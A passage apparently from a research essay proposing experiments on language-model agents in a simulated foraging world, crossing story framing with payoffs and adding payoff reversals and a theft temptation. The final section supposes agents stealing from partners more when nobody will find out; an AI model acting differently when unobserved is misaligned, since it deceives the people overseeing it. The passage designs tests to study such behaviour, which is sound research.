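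None of the societies in the table appears to have a published comparison of this sort. For TerraLingua, the simple agents could walk to the nearest food, give 5 units of energy to anyone who had helped them before, and ignore everyone else. If they formed similar communities and lived about as long as the language-model agents, the language-model agents' communities and lifespans would not be evidence of planning or role-play. A match would show only that the simple rules are enough to produce the pattern, since several mechanisms can produce it.

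### The same world with story and payoffs crossed

A decisive test would include some worlds where the story and the payoffs favor opposite choices and others where they favor the same choice.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) places 24 agents in a shared world and gives each one of two badges, 12 of each kind. The badges carry neutral letters, such as J and F or Q and X, drawn at random to keep a preference for one letter from affecting the result. Every day, each agent uses 5 units of energy and chooses one other agent to forage with. A good pairing earns each agent 3 units, and a bad one earns each 2. An agent makes two trips a day on average, one with the partner it chose and one with an agent that chose it. It therefore gains an average of 1 unit a day if all its pairings are good and loses an average of 1 if all are bad.

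Pairs with the same badge earn more in half of the worlds, and mixed pairs earn more in the other half. Agents see what each trip earned but are never told the rule, so changing the payoffs doesn't add a sentence to their prompts.

The story behind the badges varies separately. In one version, the badges belong to two feuding clans whose members side with their own clan. In the other, they belong to two villages with an old custom of foraging with someone from the other village. The measure is the share of foraging trips from day 21 to day 40 in which both agents have the same badge. If agents chose partners at random, that share would be 11/23, or about 48 percent.

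| | Same-badge pairs earn more | Mixed pairs earn more |
|---|---|---|
| Feuding clans | Role-play: high. Strategy: high. | Role-play: high. Strategy: low. |
| Exchange custom | Role-play: low. Strategy: high. | Role-play: low. Strategy: low. |

If the share is about the same in all four worlds, the badges, the model or some other feature of the set-up is producing the result. Both readings could also be partly right. Suppose the shares are 90 and 60 percent in the clan worlds and 50 and 20 percent in the exchange worlds. The story then makes a difference of 40 percentage points (an average of 75 against 35), and the payoffs make a difference of 30 (70 against 40).

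On day 41 of the 80-day run, the program reverses the payoffs without telling the agents. Strategic agents should change partners within days, whichever story they are in, while agents that follow the story should keep the same partners and lose energy. Each agent starts with 100 units of energy, enough for a typical agent to survive even if it pairs badly throughout, so deaths are less likely to distort the comparison.

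Each of the four worlds needs about 20 runs, two for each of ten rewordings of its story. Agents in the same run influence one another, so each run counts as a single observation. If each choice takes 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, all 80 runs would cost about $1,100 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Larooij and Törnberg quote. Repeating the runs on several models would still be affordable.

A simple program that prefers whichever badge has earned more on its last ten trips would also match the strategic prediction. Researchers could test whether agents plan as well as learn by posting a plain notice on day 40 of further runs, saying that the payoffs will reverse the next day. An agent that plans would switch on day 41, while the simple program would switch only after several days of poor harvests.

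An agent can choose a profitable partner without belonging to a coalition, so a last set of runs should add a temptation to steal. On some trips, one agent can take 4 units and leave its partner with nothing, when sharing would have earned them 3 each. The partner will find out who took the food only some of the time. An agent that pursues only its own energy should steal more when nobody will know. One that follows the story should steal more from the enemy clan than from its own, even when both thefts are equally safe. An agent committed to the joint gain should never steal, because each theft leaves the pair with 2 fewer units.
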